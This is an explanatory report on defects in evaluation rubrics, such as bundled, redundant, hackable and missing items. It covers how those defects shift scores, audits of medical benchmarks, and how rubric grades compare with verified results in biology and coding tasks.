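| Bundled items ("non-atomic") | Summarise an article | 10 points for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Ungrounded verification | Add up 30 invoices | 10 points for correct totals, but no answer key |
| Missing item | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points for tone and grammar only |
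| Redundant items | Write an essay | 5 points each for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Hackable | Make a recommendation | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | Write a haiku about winter | Points for five academic citations |
| Rigid | Write code that reads a data file | Points only for using one particular library |
| Miscalibrated weights | Advise whether to freeze a project | 5 points for the filename, 1 for the recommendation |

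GPT-5.2 had instructions to produce seven to ten categories and merge similar ones, which partly explains the total of nine. The first version also had a "low-signal" category, for rubrics that give nearly the same score to outputs of clearly different quality. The latest version drops that category and adds one for miscalibrated weights. Low signal is hard to judge from the rubric alone, because it also depends on which outputs people score with it.

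The latest version gives no figure for agreement among the experts. For the first version, the team had three language models label the same 50 rubrics. Pairs of models agreed on 73 to 81 percent of labels, but their kappas were only 0.24 to 0.49. Two of the models agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a rubric was hackable, but with a kappa of zero, which can happen when a defect is rare.

### How a defect changes the score

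Redundant items give extra weight to the quality they measure without anyone noticing, as the duplicated item did in the water-filter rubric. If the essay rubric in the table also had a 5-point item for accuracy, the four weights would look equal, but clarity would count for three quarters of the total.

Bundling several demands into one item forces a rater to round partial success up or down. A summary that is accurate, clear, comprehensive and concise but dull meets four of the five demands in the bundled item. One rater could justifiably give it 10 points and another 0. It would score 8 on five separate 2-point items. Similarly, when an anchor mixes two qualities, a rater has to choose between neighbouring scores for an output that has only one of them.

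If a rubric has no item for a required element, that element has a weight of zero. For example, an email without a subject line can earn full marks under the rubric in the table.

### Detecting defects automatically

To test whether defects can be detected automatically, the RIFT team deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional tasks and half for command-line tasks. The team inserted eight of the nine defects one at a time, at different levels of severity, producing 720 damaged copies. It then measured 17 features of each copy, such as the number of items, their similarity, and how many members of a five-person panel simulated by GPT-5.5 considered each item essential.

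When half the items were damaged, a simple statistical classifier identified the inserted defect in 75.0 percent of 480 cases, compared with 12.5 percent expected from guessing. It often confused subjective items with ungrounded ones and misaligned items with rigid ones. Treating each of those pairs as one category raised its accuracy to 89.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 named the defect correctly 56.7 percent of the time when given the same rubrics. It recognised only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound and missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification.

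The comparison favours the classifier because it used the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original, while Claude saw one rubric at a time and could also answer that nothing was wrong. Someone writing a new rubric has no clean original to compare it with, so the classifier would probably do worse in ordinary use.

Results were much weaker on rubrics that had not been deliberately damaged. In the first version of the study, the team tried other automatic signals on 48 of these rubrics. The best signal for subjective language had an F1 score of 0.854, where F1 combines the share of real defects that a method finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Flagging every rubric would have scored 0.843, because 35 of the 48 contained subjective language.

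Some measures of rubric quality can also reward a defect. When the team merged pairs of items, the remaining items looked more relevant to the task on average, presumably because each covered more of it. An author who revised a rubric to raise that average would end up with more bundled items.

The team also checked the original weights. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, larger weights tended to go to items that the panel considered less essential. If the panel was right, this is a serious fault, because an answer could fail on what matters most and still score well. But the panel was a language model and experts wrote the rubrics, so either could be wrong. Asking a few human experts to rank the items in those ten rubrics would settle which was right.

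### An audit of three medical benchmarks

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied the first version of RIFT to three sets of expert or case-based medical rubrics. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations and 1,135 items written by physicians. MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages and 5,262 items. LiveMedBench has 2,756 cases and 16,702 items.

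Language models audited the rubrics. The first four rows of the table give the share of items with a defect, and the last row gives the share of conversations whose rubric lacks something the user's request implied.

| Defect | HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 | HealthBench Professional, majority of five models | MentalHealthBench, GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% | 43.9% |
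| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% | 10.9% |
| Bundled | 29.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% | 11.5% |
| Missing item | 97.7% | 89.1% | 64.0% |

These rates depend heavily on the model that does the audit. On HealthBench Professional, the share of rubrics flagged as hackable ranged from 1.6 to 41.9 percent across the five models, and the share flagged as low-signal ranged from 12.4 to 89.7 percent. The models' average kappa was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the defect. The same models agreed closely when grading whether an answer met an item, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. Two graders can therefore apply an item in the same way but disagree about whether it is a good one.

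The 97.7 percent figure for missing items also makes the problem look worse than it is, because HealthBench Professional has only about two items per conversation, and a rubric that short will nearly always omit something. The figure also doesn't distinguish omitted essentials from omitted details.

No clinicians checked the labels, so nobody knows which model was most accurate. The audit can still produce a list of items for an expert to reread. The number of flagged items can be used to compare the quality of two benchmarks only if the same model audited both, and even then only a large difference would be meaningful.

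### Splitting bundled items and grading again

Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether one defect, bundling, changes scores. Many items in these benchmarks apply if an answer contains "at least one of" or "all of" the points on a list. The researchers replaced each such item with separate items that shared its points equally, and had the same model grade the same answers again. For an item worth 6 points with a list of three, the change works like this:

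| Original item | The answer | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for at least one of three points | includes one | 6 | 2 |
| Reward for all three points | includes two | 0 | 4 |
| Penalty for at least one of three errors | makes one | −6 | −2 |

The HealthBench Professional results fit this arithmetic. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" items lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points, while splitting "all of" items raised them by 19 points. If the grader had only become stricter between the two rounds, scores would have fallen in both cases.

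Over the whole benchmark, splitting every list lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, but their order stayed the same under both graders. With a seventh model added, two models 0.3 points apart changed places under one grader. On MentalHealthBench most scores rose slightly, by up to 1.8 points, because 53 percent of its "at least one" items are penalties, compared with 11 percent on HealthBench Professional. On LiveMedBench the average changed by less than a point.

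Bundling therefore changed the models' scores more than their ranking, probably because it affected all the models similarly. This matters little on a leaderboard but could matter a lot to someone who uses a fixed pass mark, since an answer that earned 6 points for one of three items would drop to 2.

The new scores are not necessarily better. Dixit and Hosseini advise rubric writers to split bundled items, but they concede that the physician may have intended the original wording. If an item lists three suitable antibiotics, a good answer needs to recommend only one, and splitting the item would reward an answer for naming all three. An "at least one" item is right when the points on its list are substitutes. Splitting makes more sense for an "all of" list whose parts are useful on their own. The researchers did not repair any of the other defects, so the audit does not estimate how much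 those affect medical scores.

### Counting each claim once

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a benchmark in which the clinicians who wrote the rubrics were not allowed to score the same claim twice in one task. If one item caused or included another, they merged the two or divided them further until a grader could judge each separately. The benchmark has 1,536 Chinese-language medical tasks and 6,411 scoring items, and each item that states a medical claim is linked to a passage in a guideline or similar source.

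Suppose one item gives 3 points for diagnosing anaemia and another gives 3 points for diagnosing iron-deficiency anaemia. An answer with the specific diagnosis gets 6 points for one claim. The author could merge the two items, or reword them as "the patient has anaemia" and "the cause is iron deficiency".

RIFT treats such links more leniently. It does not count two items as redundant merely because one depends on the other. For example, a program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, but "compiles" and "passes its tests" still provide different information, and merging them would create a bundled item. A reasonable way to decide is to ask whether a grader would learn anything from the second item after answering the first. If so, the items should stay separate, but the rubric writer should set their weights knowing that one failure can lose points on both.

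Correlations between scores can also help identify redundant items. Asthana and colleagues found correlations between the five criteria in their consulting benchmark ranging from 0.45 for data integrity and format to 0.74 for data integrity and execution. A high correlation is a good reason to reread two items side by side, but it doesn't prove that they duplicate each other, because capable systems may do well on both and completely failed outputs score zero on everything.

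A rubric whose items are linked to evidence can still have other defects. In the tasks that Zhao and colleagues based on real laboratory reports, the items for "evidence matching" required an answer to state the relevant clinical rule and name a source for it, although the prompts called only for an interpretation of the case. The ten models averaged 16.5 percent on these items and 36.6 percent on items for applying the evidence, and every model scored lower on evidence matching. By RIFT's definitions, an item like this bundles two requirements, one of which was not in the task. Zhao and colleagues argue that a named source lets a clinician check the advice, but they acknowledge that a correct conclusion can lose points. Asking for sources in the prompt would have kept that benefit and removed the ambiguity.

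### Comparing rubric scores with verified results

Software can check the results of some scientific tasks, so researchers can test whether high rubric scores go with correct answers. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 24 research questions about tumours and ageing tissue. The agents had to analyse raw measurements of gene activity at known positions in the tissue and report a conclusion in a fixed vocabulary. An agent passed only if its answer matched the target.

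Each question also had a rubric for the analysis, describing decisions that any sound approach should get right, such as comparing the correct groups of cells. Four language models applied these rubrics to the agents' complete working records. The team repeated the design in *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) with single-cell data, which record gene activity cell by cell.

| | Spatial biology | Single-cell biology |
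|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 47 of 792 (5.9%) | 125 of 1,068 (11.7%) |
| Average rubric score of passing runs | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Average rubric score of failing runs | 45.8% | 58.7% |
| Pass rate in the top tenth of rubric scores | 34% | 44% |
| Chance that a passing run outscores a failing one | 79% | 77% |
| Correlation between score and passing | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The correlations are low partly because so few runs passed. If half of the spatial biology runs had passed, with the same averages and spread, the correlation would have been about 0.46. The rubric was good at picking out promising runs, since those in the top tenth of scores passed almost six times as often as the average run, though about two thirds of them still failed. In the middle of the range, the pass rate went up and down as scores rose, so a difference of a few points between two moderate scores was poor evidence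 that one analysis was closer to the correct conclusion.

The graders in the spatial study agreed closely with one another. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.93, far higher than the correlation between the scores and the results. Scores also differed by agent after adjusting for the question and the outcome. Some agents averaged up to 26.8 points below the score expected from their results, and others up to 11.6 above. Agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models got the highest rubric scores, and all four graders came from those two companies. The graders may have favoured a familiar style of work. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most passes, with 8 of 72, but averaged only 46.5 percent on the rubric. In the same software setup, GPT-5.4 passed 4 of 72 and averaged about 63 percent.

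However, a difference of four passes could easily be chance. The best agents pass only 8 of 72 runs, so a ranking by passes is unreliable, and a mismatch with the rubric ranking is weak evidence against the rubric.

There is more data on software. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a rubric for each programming task after exploring the existing code. Another model graded 7,291 proposed changes from fifteen systems without running them. For a given task, a change that passed the tests outscored one that failed about 83 percent of the time, which is close to the biology figures. The scores ranked systems much more clearly, because most of the noise in individual scores averages out over nearly 500 changes per system. Ranking the systems by the scores of their failed changes alone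 matched the ranking by share of tasks solved almost perfectly (Spearman correlation 0.968), so the better systems also met more of the requirements when they failed.

This check covers only the order of the scores, not their values. Gerek and colleagues do not treat a score of 80 percent as an 80 percent chance of passing.

The verified result can also be wrong. Gerek and colleagues found that some disagreements between rubric and test arose because the test did not match the task. Others came from faults that a reader could not see without running the code, and the rest from mistakes in the rubric or the grading. In spatial biology, some agents lost credit for using a term outside the permitted vocabulary. When a rubric and a test disagree, someone has to read the output to find out which is wrong.

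Evaluators mostly need expert raters where no such test exists. Language models also did the grading in all three studies, and the biology rubrics covered the agents' working as well as their final answers. The results are a reason not to read too much into moderate scores, but they don't give a figure that an evaluator could apply to experts rating philosophical arguments.

### Better essays with more errors

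Where there is no verified result, an evaluator can compare one part of a rubric with an overall judgement of quality. No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* does this for factual accuracy. The organisation runs school assessments in which teachers and AI compare essays, including one in which about 4,000 pupils wrote about the Battle of Hastings. An AI system listed every factual claim in a sample of these essays and checked whether it was true. Essays with more false statements got higher scores on average, although the staff had expected accurate essays to score slightly better.

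One of the best essays begins with the wrong date for the battle, 14 February 1066 instead of 14 October. One of the worst is very short and contains no errors. Both the teachers and the AI preferred the essay with the wrong date. Pupils who write more and attempt more difficult points have more chances to make mistakes, while a pupil who doesn't know the date can avoid an error by leaving it out.

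Suppose one essay makes 40 claims, 4 of them false, and another makes 5 claims, all true. The short essay scores higher if the rubric counts errors or measures the share of claims that are true (100 percent against 90). If each true claim instead earns a point and each false one subtracts $p$ points, the long essay gets $36 - 4p$ and the short one gets 5, so the long essay scores higher as long as $p$ is below 7.75. Counting errors favours the short essay because it gives no credit for the long essay's 36 true claims.

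No More Marking concludes that markers should judge extended writing as a whole, and that schools should test facts with a separate quiz. It argues that strict penalties for errors teach pupils to write short, cautious pieces. The same incentive would apply to a language model in training.

The case for tolerating errors is weaker for much AI output, because a wrong dose can make an otherwise excellent medical answer dangerous, while a wrong month in a schoolchild's essay does little harm. The overall judgements could also be too generous, since markers who enjoyed a fluent essay may have overlooked its mistakes. No More Marking does not report the size of the correlation, so the strength of the pattern is unclear. A rubric with required elements also removes part of the problem, because a writer can no longer avoid a penalty by leaving the subject out.

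Rubrics that mostly list merits have the opposite bias, towards longer answers. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same tasks, and scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every extra 1,000 characters. Some of that increase may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful advice. When they adjusted all ten models' scores for length, the ranking stayed the same on the laboratory reports, but different models took second and fifth place on the shorter cases. A rubric author can run the same experiment before publishing a benchmark, then ask experts whether the longer answers are better.
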